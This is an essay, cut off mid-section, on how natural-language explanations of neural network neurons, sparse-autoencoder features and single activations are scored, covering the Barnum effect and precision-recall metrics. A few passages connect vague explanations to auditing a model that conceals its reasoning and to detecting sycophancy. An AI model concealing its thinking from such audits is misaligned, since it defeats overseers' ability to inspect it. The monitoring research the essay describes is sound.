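# Measuring how informative natural-language explanations of neural network internals are

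## What is explained, and how explanations are usually scored

A natural-language explanation of a neural network's internals is a short English text that describes what some part of the network represents. Language models now write most of these explanations, because a large network has millions of parts and people are slow to label them. Researchers usually score an explanation by checking whether it fits the behavior of the part it describes. How much a reader learns from the explanation is a separate question and is harder to measure.

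### Neurons, features and single activations

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation, which has several thousand entries in a mid-sized model. Any information the model has computed about the text so far, such as its language, its topic or the likely next word, must be in those numbers, because the later layers receive no other input. Researchers also use "activation" for a single number in the list.

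A neuron is one of the simplest units inside a layer. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) define it as one intermediate dimension of the layer's feed-forward part and count it as firing when its value is positive. A firing neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by that value, to the running activation that all the layers share (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Many neurons seem to fire on unrelated inputs, which makes them hard to label even though they look like the obvious units to label. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that fired on cat faces and on the fronts of cars.

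Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were a response to this. An SAE is a separate network that rebuilds an activation *x* as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*)·*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)·*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ(*x*)·*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is a direction in activation space, and each weight *f*(*x*) is zero or positive. Training penalizes both the error of the sum and the size of the weights, so nearly all the weights are zero on any given token. A direction together with its weight is a feature, and the feature fires wherever its weight is above zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a given token. One feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another on discussions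 of neuroscience.

Researchers again disagree about whether SAEs are needed for this. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence of jumbled neurons, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. But in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) got significantly higher scores for explanations of SAE features than of neurons. The dispute matters little for scoring, because neurons and features each assign one number to each token, so the same tests work on both.

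The important difference is between a feature and a single activation. A feature is a rule that assigns a number to every token of any text given to the network, so an explanation of it is a claim about all those texts, and anyone can test that claim on texts the explainer never saw. A single activation is the network's state at one layer, on one token of one text, so there are no other occurrences on which to test an explanation of it. "Mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge" could explain a feature, while an explanation of one activation might combine the content of several features, such as "cheerful travel blog, first person, about to name a bridge in San Francisco".

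### How the explanations are written

Researchers usually explain a feature by having a language model summarize the inputs that activate the feature most. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this method at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applying it to the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL, took the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly, and had GPT-4 write a short explanation of what the neuron fires on. Paulo and colleagues later built an open pipeline for SAE features. The pipeline gives the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and costs about $200 per million features. Explanations written from only the excerpts with the strongest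 activations were concise and specific but missed weaker cases, while those written from the whole range of strengths were sometimes too broad to capture anything meaningful.

To explain single activations, researchers train a language model to take the activation itself as input. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a growing family of these models, called verbalizers, and activation oracles are the ones that answer questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) put placeholder tokens into a prompt, add the activation to the oracle's own internal vectors at those positions, and then ask a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the tokens just before or after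 the activation. The oracles could then handle questions quite unlike these. In one test, the oracle had to name a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never state. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The amount of detail in an oracle's explanation depends heavily on the question, and a yes-or-no question gets a very short answer.

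A natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains an activation without needing a question or labeled answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models that begin as copies of the model under study. A verbalizer describes the activation in a few short paragraphs, and a partner model tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. The researchers first train both on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for explanations that help its partner rebuild the activation more accurately. This reward doesn't require readable English, but the early summaries and a penalty for drifting away from them keep the explanations legible. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line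 of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the explanation already mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme that the model went on to write. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that accurate reconstruction shows the text is enough to identify the activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly.

### Four scores on one invented feature

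Suppose an SAE feature fires on the names of drugs, mostly in dosing instructions. In the sentence "Take 200 mg of ibuprofen twice a day", counting each word as one token, its value is 8 on "ibuprofen", 2 on "mg" and 0 everywhere else. An explainer model has summarized the feature's strongest examples as "names of drugs in dosing instructions".

The simplest way to score an explanation is to have a person or a model read it beside a text on which the feature fired and rate how well the two match. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus do this on a scale from 0, for completely irrelevant, to 3, for a feature that "cleanly identifies the activating text". The human raters in the study by Paulo and colleagues used a four-step scale, from an explanation with no relation to the text to one that describes the activation of the tokens. The drug explanation would get the top rating on either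 scale. According to Feldhus and Kopf, raters usually work from high-activating examples, and a rater who sees only those never sees a text on which the feature doesn't fire.

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring, in which a second model, the simulator, is given the explanation and a text and predicts the feature's value on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values, where 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 means they have no linear relation. On the ibuprofen sentence, the true values are 0, 0, 2, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0. A simulator working from the drug explanation might predict 9 on "ibuprofen" and 0 elsewhere, which gives a correlation of 0.97. Predicting 9 instead of 8 doesn't lower the score, because correlation ignores scale, and missing the small value on "mg" lowers it only slightly.

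In practice, a simulation score is calculated over tokens pooled from many texts. Neurons fire so rarely that a random sample of texts may contain almost no activations, so Bills and colleagues also reported scores on a mix of top-activating and random texts. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the average neuron in layer 10 scored only 0.147 even on that mix. In its summary of the project, OpenAI reported just over 1,000 explanations with a score of 0.8 or more, out of 307,200 neurons, and acknowledged that the vast majority score poorly. The correlation also substitutes for a more direct test that was too expensive to run widely, which replaces the neuron's true values with the simulated ones inside the network and measures how much the output changes.

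Detection is a simpler task. The reader (in practice, a language model) sees a whole text and the explanation, and answers whether the feature fires anywhere in that text. Paulo and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that SAE features rarely fire, so most of what there is to predict is whether a feature fires at all. They test each explanation on 100 texts where the feature fires, ten from each tenth of its range of strength, and 100 where it does not. Suppose that with the drug explanation the reader accepts 90 of the firing texts, missing ten that name a drug but no dose, and wrongly accepts 2 of the others. It is right on 90 + 98 of 200 texts, or 94%.

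Fuzzing applies the same yes-or-no judgment to individual tokens. The researcher marks some tokens in texts where the feature fires, and the reader judges whether the marks are in the right places. The marks are correct in "Take 200 «mg» of «ibuprofen» twice a day" and wrong in "«Take» 200 mg of ibuprofen twice «a» day". In an early version of its pipeline, the research group EleutherAI used 70 marked texts per feature, 50 with correct marks and 20 with marks on randomly chosen tokens where the feature did not fire. It averaged the accuracy on the two groups so that the larger one would not count for more. If the reader accepts 48 of the 50 and rejects 18 of the 20, the score is the average of 96% and 90%, or 93%.

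Detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, and their scores match human ratings about as well. Across 81 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This is decent evidence that the scores track fit, but weaker evidence of anything more, because the raters' scale doesn't cover how many other texts an explanation would fit equally well.

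With a less precise explanation, "words to do with medicine", the simulator spreads its guesses over the ibuprofen sentence (2, 3, 6, 0, 9, 2, 0, 2) but still gets the peak right. In detection, the reader accepts all 100 firing texts, including the ten that the precise explanation missed. It also accepts 4 of the 100 other texts, a small number because few random web texts are about medicine. In fuzzing, it accepts all 50 correct markings and rejects 17 of the 20 wrong ones.

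| Score (invented figures) | "names of drugs in dosing instructions" | "words to do with medicine" |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, 0 to 3 | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Simulation | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Detection | 94% | 98% |
| Fuzzing | 93% | 92.5% |

A reader who has only the second explanation could not tell this feature from one for symptoms or one for hospitals. Yet the second explanation scores barely worse overall, and it even scores higher on detection because it is vaguer. These figures are made up, but the problem has been known since the method was first developed. The contributions list of Bills and colleagues credits team member Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were overly broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Given the explanation "the word stop", a simulator could mark every "stop" in the sample and still reach a high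 correlation.

An overly broad explanation is harder to catch when it describes a single activation, because there is no set of texts where a feature stays inactive to test it against. "The model is reading a request and working out how to reply" is true of many activations in any chat, and a judge who checks only for truth will pass it. (Psychologists call a similar tendency in people the Barnum effect, in which they accept a description that fits nearly everyone as a portrait of themselves.) Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA's claims about the theme of a text were correct more often than its claims about specifics, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) accordingly describes reading the explanations for themes rather than for single claims. This is a sensible way to guard against invented details, but it relies on the claims that rule out the fewest possibilities.

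A high score can therefore show that an explanation is true without showing that a reader learns anything from it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers commonly use NLAs to audit models before release. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a reason to expect more such reading of internals: models do more of their thinking without writing it down. An auditor whose explanations would fit any transcript could clear a model that is concealing something, even if every explanation were true.

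## The Barnum effect and descriptions that fit almost anything

Psychologists ran into the same problem with personality tests in the 1940s. A test produced a description of a person, the person agreed that it fitted, and the tester took the agreement as evidence that the test worked. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) showed with a classroom experiment that such agreement is weak evidence.

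### Forer's experiment and the matching test

Forer had 39 psychology students fill in a questionnaire about topics such as hobbies, reading and secret hopes, and promised each of them a short personality sketch based on it. A week later every student received a typed sketch with their own name on it. The sketches all contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", and most of the statements came from a newsstand astrology book. The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic personality characteristics. Sixteen gave it a 5 and 18 gave it a 4, and the mean was about 4.3. They also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and on average accepted 10.2 of the 13.

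The students may have been right about the statements. All but one accepted the line about self-criticism, and it was probably true of nearly all of them. Forer compares such statements to saying that someone has two eyes, which is correct but doesn't distinguish one person from another. Some of the statements were less general, and only 12 students accepted "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic". The students' clearer mistake was to rate the questionnaire highly as a personality test. All but one gave it a 4 or 5, and these ratings weren't significantly related to how many statements a student had accepted. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4.

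In-Mind's *Horoscopes* (2024) traces the name "Barnum effect" to a 1956 article by the psychologist Paul Meehl. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985), a review of the research that followed Forer, describes P. T. Barnum as a circus owner whose formula for success was to have a little something for everybody. Dickson and Kelly object to the view that the subjects of these experiments are just gullible. People accept many of the statements because they do fit and there is nothing to compare them with.

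Researchers can control for the Barnum effect by giving people several personality profiles, only one of which is their own, and asking them to pick it out. A profile that fits everyone doesn't help them choose, however accurate it seems when read alone. Forer already knew of matching studies, which had supported trained clinicians' readings of some psychological tests but not the claims of handwriting analysts.

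In the best-known example, *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (Carlson, 1983), astrologers wrote personality profiles from volunteers' birth charts. Each of 83 volunteers then tried to pick their own profile out of three. Guessing would succeed a third of the time, and the astrologers advising on the experiment had predicted at least half. The volunteers succeeded 33.7% of the time. To check whether some profiles appealed to people in general, a control group of 94 people chose from the same sets of three, none written for them. They picked the volunteer's profile 44.7% of the time, which Carlson attributed to chance.

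Carlson nevertheless drew no conclusion from this half of the experiment, because the volunteers couldn't reliably recognize their own results from a respected personality questionnaire either. They chose correctly 44.6% of the time, which for a group of 56 is too close to the chance rate of one third to rule out guessing. A failed match can therefore mean that the description contains nothing distinctive, or that the reader can't use what it contains. Carlson, who published the experiment in *Nature* in 1985 as *A double-blind test of astrology*, avoided this problem in the other half by having astrologers do the matching. They matched each of 116 birth charts to one of three sets of questionnaire results, and were right 34% of the time. Critics have since disputed the statistics, and in one reanalysis the astrologers did marginally better than chance.

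A matching test of neural network explanations has the same weakness, since the reader is usually a language model and may be bad at the task. The test should therefore include some descriptions that researchers already know are good. If the reader fails on those too, its failure on the other descriptions is not evidence against them.

### What counts as a Barnum description

A Barnum description is true of nearly every member of the reference population, but raters still score it as accurate for an individual member. The reference population is the set of inputs, features or activations used to measure how widely a description holds. The term "Barnum" comes from psychology, and interpretability researchers more often call such descriptions vague or generic.

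Both words also cover other faults. Suppose a model is multiplying 19 by 21 and has just written "(20 − 1)(20 + 1) = 400 − 1 = 399". It is about to check its answer by looking at the last digits. A verbalizer describes the activation at "399", and the reference population is 1,000 activations from transcripts of the model reasoning about many kinds of problems.

| Kind of description | Example | True here? | Activations it fits, of 1,000 (invented) |
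|---|---|---|---|
| Barnum | "The model is working on a problem and keeping track of its progress." | Yes | 980 |
| False | "The model is counting the ways to arrange the letters of a word." | No | 10 |
| Hedged | "The model may be about to check the last digits." | Yes | 5, without the "may" |
| Uncheckable | "The model finds the symmetry of the two numbers satisfying." | Unknown | Unknown |
| Specific but shared | "The model is multiplying two numbers by using a difference of squares." | Yes | 3 |

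The false description contains plenty of information, but all of it is wrong, and a reader who compares it with the transcript will notice. The hedged description makes a claim that would fit only a handful of activations, and "may" expresses how confident the verbalizer is in that claim. It can still look like a Barnum description because both sound cautious. A hedge without a stated probability also makes the sentence nearly impossible to refute, so a verbalizer that hedges every claim this way isn't much more useful than one that writes Barnum descriptions.

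A Barnum description is usually easy to check, but it passes every time. Comparing it with other activations quickly reveals the problem, because it fits them too. This comparison doesn't help with an uncheckable description, such as a claim about the model's satisfaction, because nobody can say which activations the claim fits. Researchers often treat the two kinds of description as the same. For example, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes vague output as "generic (and therefore unfalsifiable)".

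The difference-of-squares description is precise by ordinary standards, and it greatly narrows the choice among 1,000 assorted activations. But it fits almost every token in this stretch of the transcript, so it wouldn't help a reader pick out this activation from its neighbors. It also fits any other transcript in which the model uses the same trick.

A description that is useful for one population can also be a Barnum description for another. "The model is doing arithmetic" would be informative about an activation from random web text, but nearly uninformative if all the transcripts were arithmetic problems. A claim that a description is generic therefore needs to specify the population.

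### How to win by saying nothing

A score that rewards truth alone doesn't merely overlook Barnum descriptions. It makes them the safest thing to write, by a short argument:

1. Whatever follows from a true description is also true.
2. The score gives full marks to any true description.
3. The explainer is free to give any of them.
4. So an explainer can get full marks on every activation with "the model is processing text".

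*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* formalizes this problem. It considers the set of all accounts that are true of an activation. This set contains everything its members entail, so it always includes empty accounts. A game that rewards any member of the set "can therefore be won by saying nothing".

Anything that follows from a true description is also true. If "the model is multiplying 19 by 21" is a true description of a single activation, so are "the model is multiplying" and "the model is processing text". An explanation of a feature is different because it is a rule about when the feature fires, and a broader rule doesn't follow from a narrower one. If a feature fires on exactly the names of drugs in dosing instructions, the rule "words to do with medicine" is false, and testing it on texts where the feature doesn't fire may show this. The broadest rule, "fires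 on any text", would be wrong on all such texts and score only 50% in a detection test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing texts. An overly broad explanation of a feature can therefore pass only if the non-firing texts in the test don't show that it is too broad.

Uncertainty strengthens the incentive to be vague. Suppose a verbalizer assigns a 60% probability to the model using a difference of squares, 90% to it multiplying, and 100% to it processing text. If a true description scores 1 and a false one 0, these probabilities are also the expected scores, so the vaguest description does best. Adding detail also lowers the expected score. Five independent claims that are each 90% likely are all true only 59% of the time, so a verbalizer would score higher by leaving out most of the claims it has good evidence for.

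A judge who checks only for truth gives full marks to any true description, however vague. It is more debatable whether human raters, and language models that imitate them, do the same when nobody tells them to penalize vagueness, but most of the evidence from psychology suggests that they do. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1977 study by Greene, whose subjects rated a general profile as accurate. When Greene asked them directly whether it described them as unique persons, they said it did not, and they realized that it would fit their classmates equally well. Harris and Greene found in 1984 that people rated Barnum profiles as more accurate but less individual than their genuine test results. Raters in both studies could recognize an empty description but didn't give it a lower accuracy score. In other studies, subjects seem not to have noticed that a profile was general, and rated it as truer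 of themselves than of people in general.

The Barnum effect comes partly from vanity, since people accept flattering profiles more readily than unflattering ones. A language model judging an explanation of an activation presumably has no such stake, so Forer's mean rating of 4.3 is a poor guide to how lenient it would be. The finding about which question raters are answering seems more likely to carry over. A judge that is supposed to penalize uninformative explanations should therefore be asked about this separately, for example by asking how many other activations the explanation would fit.

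How easily an explainer can get away with empty descriptions depends on the method. Training rewards a natural language autoencoder for accurate reconstruction, not for truth. If the verbalizer always wrote "the model is processing text", its partner model would have to produce the same vector every time, and the reward would be low. This limits empty explanations during training, but the problem returns if a researcher later grades the explanations only for truth. An activation oracle has more room to give empty answers, because it answers whatever question it is asked, and many questions have a true but nearly uninformative answer.

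An explainer can give descriptions that fit almost anything without evading on purpose. Dickson and Kelly note that clients may praise clinicians more for general interpretations than for accurate and specific ones, which reinforces the habit of giving general ones. Training can have a similar effect on a verbalizer.

### Generic answers from activation oracles

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the oracles released by Karvonen and colleagues, mainly on the reasoning of Qwen3 32B. They probed the oracle at 77 points in 33 transcripts, on subjects from geometry to logic puzzles, and found that 49.4% of its answers were vague or generic. When asked whether the model was uncertain and about what, the oracle often answered "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which would fit most math problems. In one puzzle about truth-tellers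 and liars, the model suspected that it had missed a constraint, but the oracle answered that the model was uncertain "whether the logical deductions are consistent with the given conditions".

Claude Opus decided which answers were generic, and the write-up doesn't give the criteria it used. With only 77 probes, the figure could easily be ten points too high or too low. A more direct measurement, similar to Forer's count of accepted statements, would try each answer on the other 32 transcripts and count how many it fits. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) overstates the result when it reports that about half of the answers were too generic to be checked, since an answer can be generic and still easy to check.

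Another experiment in the study shows more clearly how a truth check can mislead. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, such as a swimming pool's length and width. They took 54 neutral phrases, like "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning and asked the oracle at each phrase whether the model was missing information. The oracle answered yes 78% of the time for the incomplete problems, which would seem fairly reliable to a judge who saw only those. But it also answered yes 59% of the time for the complete problems, and it never identified the missing fact. The researchers then inserted the phrases from the complete problems into the reasoning about the incomplete ones, so that the oracle received activations for the same words in the context of a different problem. Its answer was the same in 53 of 54 cases. "The model is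 missing information" isn't strictly a Barnum description, because it is false of the complete problems, but only a comparison shows how little the oracle's answer depends on the problem.

The oracle's specific answers were often wrong. During a problem about arranging plates, it described the model as considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA", and during one about ice cubes in a frying pan, its answer mentioned eggs laid by hens. The researchers also queried it at about 2,300 points where the model was about to reconsider its reasoning. Roughly 10% of its answers were both correct and specific. That fell to about 5% after they removed the cases that another language model could answer from the preceding text alone.

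The oracle did better when it couldn't give a generic answer. Given four plausible reasons why the model was changing course, it chose the right one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the same few words. This is a version of the psychologists' matching test, though with 15 questions the gap is about three answers. The oracle could also be specific without being given options. When the researchers pushed the model very slightly toward talking like a pirate, the oracle mentioned "the mysteries of the sea", even though an outside reader couldn't yet find any change in the model's text.

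Jakkli and colleagues allow that they may have evaluated the oracles wrongly, and in the conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, they write that the limitations "look fixable". Bauer and colleagues, who include Karvonen and Nanda, agree that the oracles are vague and blame the training data. One of the original training sets included questions about prompt details that were often missing from the activations, which they think taught the oracle to guess and probably to be vague. They replaced it with questions about what the model would go on to think, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far but plausibly answerable from the activations. With this and several other changes, the oracle's specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is the chance level, which is a real improvement but still low.

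The new training data at first lowered the oracle's score for avoiding hallucinations. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to the oracle's more specific claims, because a judge can more easily catch errors in specific claims than in generic ones. This is an example, from a real benchmark, of the incentive to be vague described above. Further changes raised the score from 68.8% to 84.6%, so the oracle didn't have to stay vague to avoid errors.

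Bauer and colleagues also argue that some tests gave the oracle too little to work with. The original oracle's explanations of why a model was about to reconsider averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received only the last activation, and 2.10 when it received the last 50. A single activation may sometimes support only a vague answer, although "not sure" would be more helpful in that case.

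Bauer and colleagues' other defense is less convincing. Jakkli and colleagues had found the oracle close to chance at detecting sycophancy, meaning answers that a model changes to please the user. Bauer and colleagues call this largely a calibration artifact. They argue that the oracle tends to output "No" for every case, which ruins its accuracy even when it gives "Yes" a higher score in sycophantic cases. On their own sycophancy task, its accuracy was 50%, but it ranked a sycophantic case above an ordinary one 83% of the time. However, Jakkli and colleagues had already used this ranking measure, and their best result was 60%, so the difference must come from something else, perhaps the task or the model.

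It is also hard to tell how much vaguer one oracle is than another. Bauer and colleagues struggled to get a language model to separate good oracle answers from bad ones, even with an explicit rubric, and they recommend checking judgments of vagueness by hand. Both the 49.4% and the rise to 0.205 depend on language-model judges.

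## Which metrics notice a description that is too general or too specific

An explanation of a feature or neuron can be too general, so that it fits inputs that don't activate the feature, or too specific, so that it leaves out inputs that do. Researchers can count both kinds of error, but several common metrics count only one. Others count both, but on samples where inputs rarely fit the explanation without activating the feature.

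### Recall, precision and a neuron for pets

To count the mistakes, a researcher first reduces everything to yes-or-no answers. The feature counts as firing if its value passes some threshold, such as zero or the top 5% of its values, and a person or a model judges whether each input fits the description. Every input then falls into one of four groups:

| | Feature fires | Feature stays silent |
|---|---|---|
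| Description fits | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Description doesn't fit | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Four measures follow from these counts:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of firing inputs that fit the description.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of fitting inputs on which the feature fires.
- Intersection over union (IoU) = TP / (TP + FP + FN), the overlap between the firing inputs and the fitting inputs, divided by everything in either group.
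- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two metrics always rank descriptions in the same order. All these definitions treat the description as a prediction of when the feature fires, but some papers treat the feature as a detector for the concept, which swaps precision and recall.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on pets. The six test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. The F1 column is calculated from the paper's counts.

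| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

When the right description is "pet", "animal" gets the same recall as "pet", and "dog" and "cat" get the same precision as "pet". IoU and F1 reach 1 only for the right description, but they don't show whether a wrong one is too general or too specific, so precision and recall are worth reporting alongside them.

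Raters who see only a neuron's top-activating inputs measure only recall. Each of these inputs is either a true positive or a false negative, so the share that fit the description is TP / (TP + FN). If the neuron responds to one kind of animal, the descriptions "animal" and "thing" both get a perfect score. This recall also covers only part of the neuron's behavior, because the raters never see its weaker activations.

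### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues generalized the pets example into two tests for metrics. They started with a neuron or other unit and labels for which inputs contained the concept that best described it. In the missing-labels test, they deleted half of the positive labels at random, as if the description had become too specific. In the extra-labels test, they marked random inputs without the concept as positive until the number of positive labels doubled, as if the description had become too general. A usable metric should give a lower score in both cases.

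The bar was low. On a scale from 0 to 1, a drop of more than 0.001 was enough, and a metric passed if its score dropped for more than 90% of units in each test. They ran the tests on real units from image and language models in eight settings, and on idealized units that matched a concept perfectly. Of 18 metrics, Oikarinen and colleagues found that only five passed:

- F1.
- IoU.
- Correlation between the unit's values and the labels.
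- Cosine similarity, which is correlation without first subtracting the averages.
- The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over the levels of recall that different cutoffs produce.

Recall failed the extra-labels test completely, since its score never dropped. Precision failed the missing-labels test. Less predictably, some standard measures that use all four counts failed too, including accuracy and the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen firing input has a higher label than a randomly chosen silent one, with ties counting as half. Mean activation difference also failed. It is the unit's average value on inputs that fit the description minus its average on inputs that don't.

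### Why rare features hide the mistakes

Most of these failures come from features that rarely fire. Suppose a researcher has 100,000 texts and two features, each with a value of 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise. The common feature fires on 20,000 texts and the rare one on 100. Each feature has one description that is too general, which fits all the firing texts plus an equal number of silent ones, and one that is too specific, which fits only half of the firing texts. A perfect description would score 1 on every row of the table.

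| Score | Too general, common feature | Too general, rare feature | Too specific, common feature | Too specific, rare feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.9995 |
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.9995 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.9995 |
| Correlation | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Accuracy is nearly perfect for both wrong descriptions of the rare feature, because almost all the texts are true negatives. AUC is also nearly perfect for the description that is too general. When the labels are yes or no, AUC is the average of recall and the true-negative rate, TN / (TN + FP). The rare feature has only 100 false positives among its 99,900 silent texts, so the true-negative rate stays close to 1. Precision falls to 0.5, because those 100 false positives are half of the 200 texts that fit the description.

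Mean activation difference has the opposite weakness, because it barely drops when a description is too specific. If the description of the rare feature fits only 50 of the 100 texts that activate it, those 50 still have an average value of 1. The other 50 are grouped with the 99,900 texts where the feature is inactive and raise that group's average to only 0.0005. The score therefore falls from 1 to 0.9995, which gives a researcher almost no reason to prefer the complete description.

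The experiments followed the same pattern. For idealized units that fired on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra-labels test. As the units fired less often, the metrics that failed gave almost the same score to the perfect description and the overly general one. A metric that works only for common features is therefore a poor choice for SAEs.

Using 100 firing and 100 silent texts in the detection test does not solve the imbalance problem, because the test's accuracy is then the average of recall and the true-negative rate. This metric, called balanced accuracy, failed the extra-labels test. In the invented drug example, "names of drugs in dosing instructions" scored 94% and "words to do with medicine" scored 98%. Suppose the feature fires on one text in 1,000, and the reader wrongly accepts 2% of silent texts with the precise description and 4% with the vague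 one, as in that test. In 100,000 texts, the precise description would produce 90 true positives and 1,998 false ones, for an F1 of 0.08. The vague one would produce 100 true positives and 3,996 false ones, for an F1 of 0.05. The precise description now scores higher, but both scores are low.

These F1 figures are uncertain because 2 and 4 errors among 100 silent texts are too few to tell the two rates apart. Some of the errors may also come from the reader rather than the description. When a feature is rare, even a small error rate among silent inputs matters a lot, and a small sample can't measure it.

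Whether a metric passes these tests can depend on how the inputs are sampled. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated OpenAI's mix of top-activating and random texts with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of a unit's activations and 25 random ones. Correlation had passed both tests on a uniform sample, but on this mix its score dropped for only 60% of real units in the extra-labels test. False positives can appear only among the random inputs. If false positives make up one input in 1,000, a random 25 will contain one about 2.5% of the time. The rest of the time, the test measures something close to recall.

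Random labels only crudely imitate vagueness, since real descriptions go wrong by naming a broader category. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories and got essentially the same results. They also tested the metrics on units with a known function, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, measuring how reliably each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where random guessing gets about 0 and perfect separation gets 1, correlation came first with 0.88, F1 and IoU got 0.81, and recall got 0.67. Correlation on the mixed sample got only 0.66. Precision still got 0.80 despite failing a sanity check, so a metric that fails can be useful for some comparisons. A metric that passes can still have flaws. Cosine similarity came second, but adding a constant to all of a unit's values changes its score, while correlation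 is unaffected.

### High scores under a stricter test

Two years before these sanity checks, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* how much the choice of inputs mattered for OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 of the about 1,700 neurons whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on all the inputs the explanation describes and on no others.

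The researchers measured precision and recall separately. For precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each in a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on it. For recall, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fitted the explanation. Mean precision was 0.64, mean recall was 0.50, and mean F1 was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons got an F1 of zero, so the real explanations did contain information about their neurons. A neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in a test sentence but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

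Huang and colleagues explain the gap with the example of a neuron that fires on "2000" but not on "2001", although its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The simulation score came from ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random ones will include it about 0.5% of the time. The rest of the time, the explanation can get a perfect score. Testing the explanation on strings it describes would immediately reveal the mistake, because half of them would contain "2001".

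The result isn't quite as bad for the explanations as it looks. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI had claimed only that an explanation scoring above 0.8 accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activations. An explanation can meet that standard and still have low recall on weak activations. The precision that Huang and colleagues report also depends on which examples GPT-3.5 listed, because the measure gives a rare phrase as much weight as a common one. Both the neurons and the explainer are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current explanations, though the lesson about sampling still applies.

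### Looking for false positives on purpose

Writing new inputs from the description, as Huang and colleagues did, is an efficient way to find out that it is too general. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, built this into a set of four separate scores:

- Clarity measures whether texts that a language model writes from the description activate the feature more than random texts do.
- Responsiveness makes a similar comparison with natural texts, after a language model has rated how clearly each one expresses the described concept.
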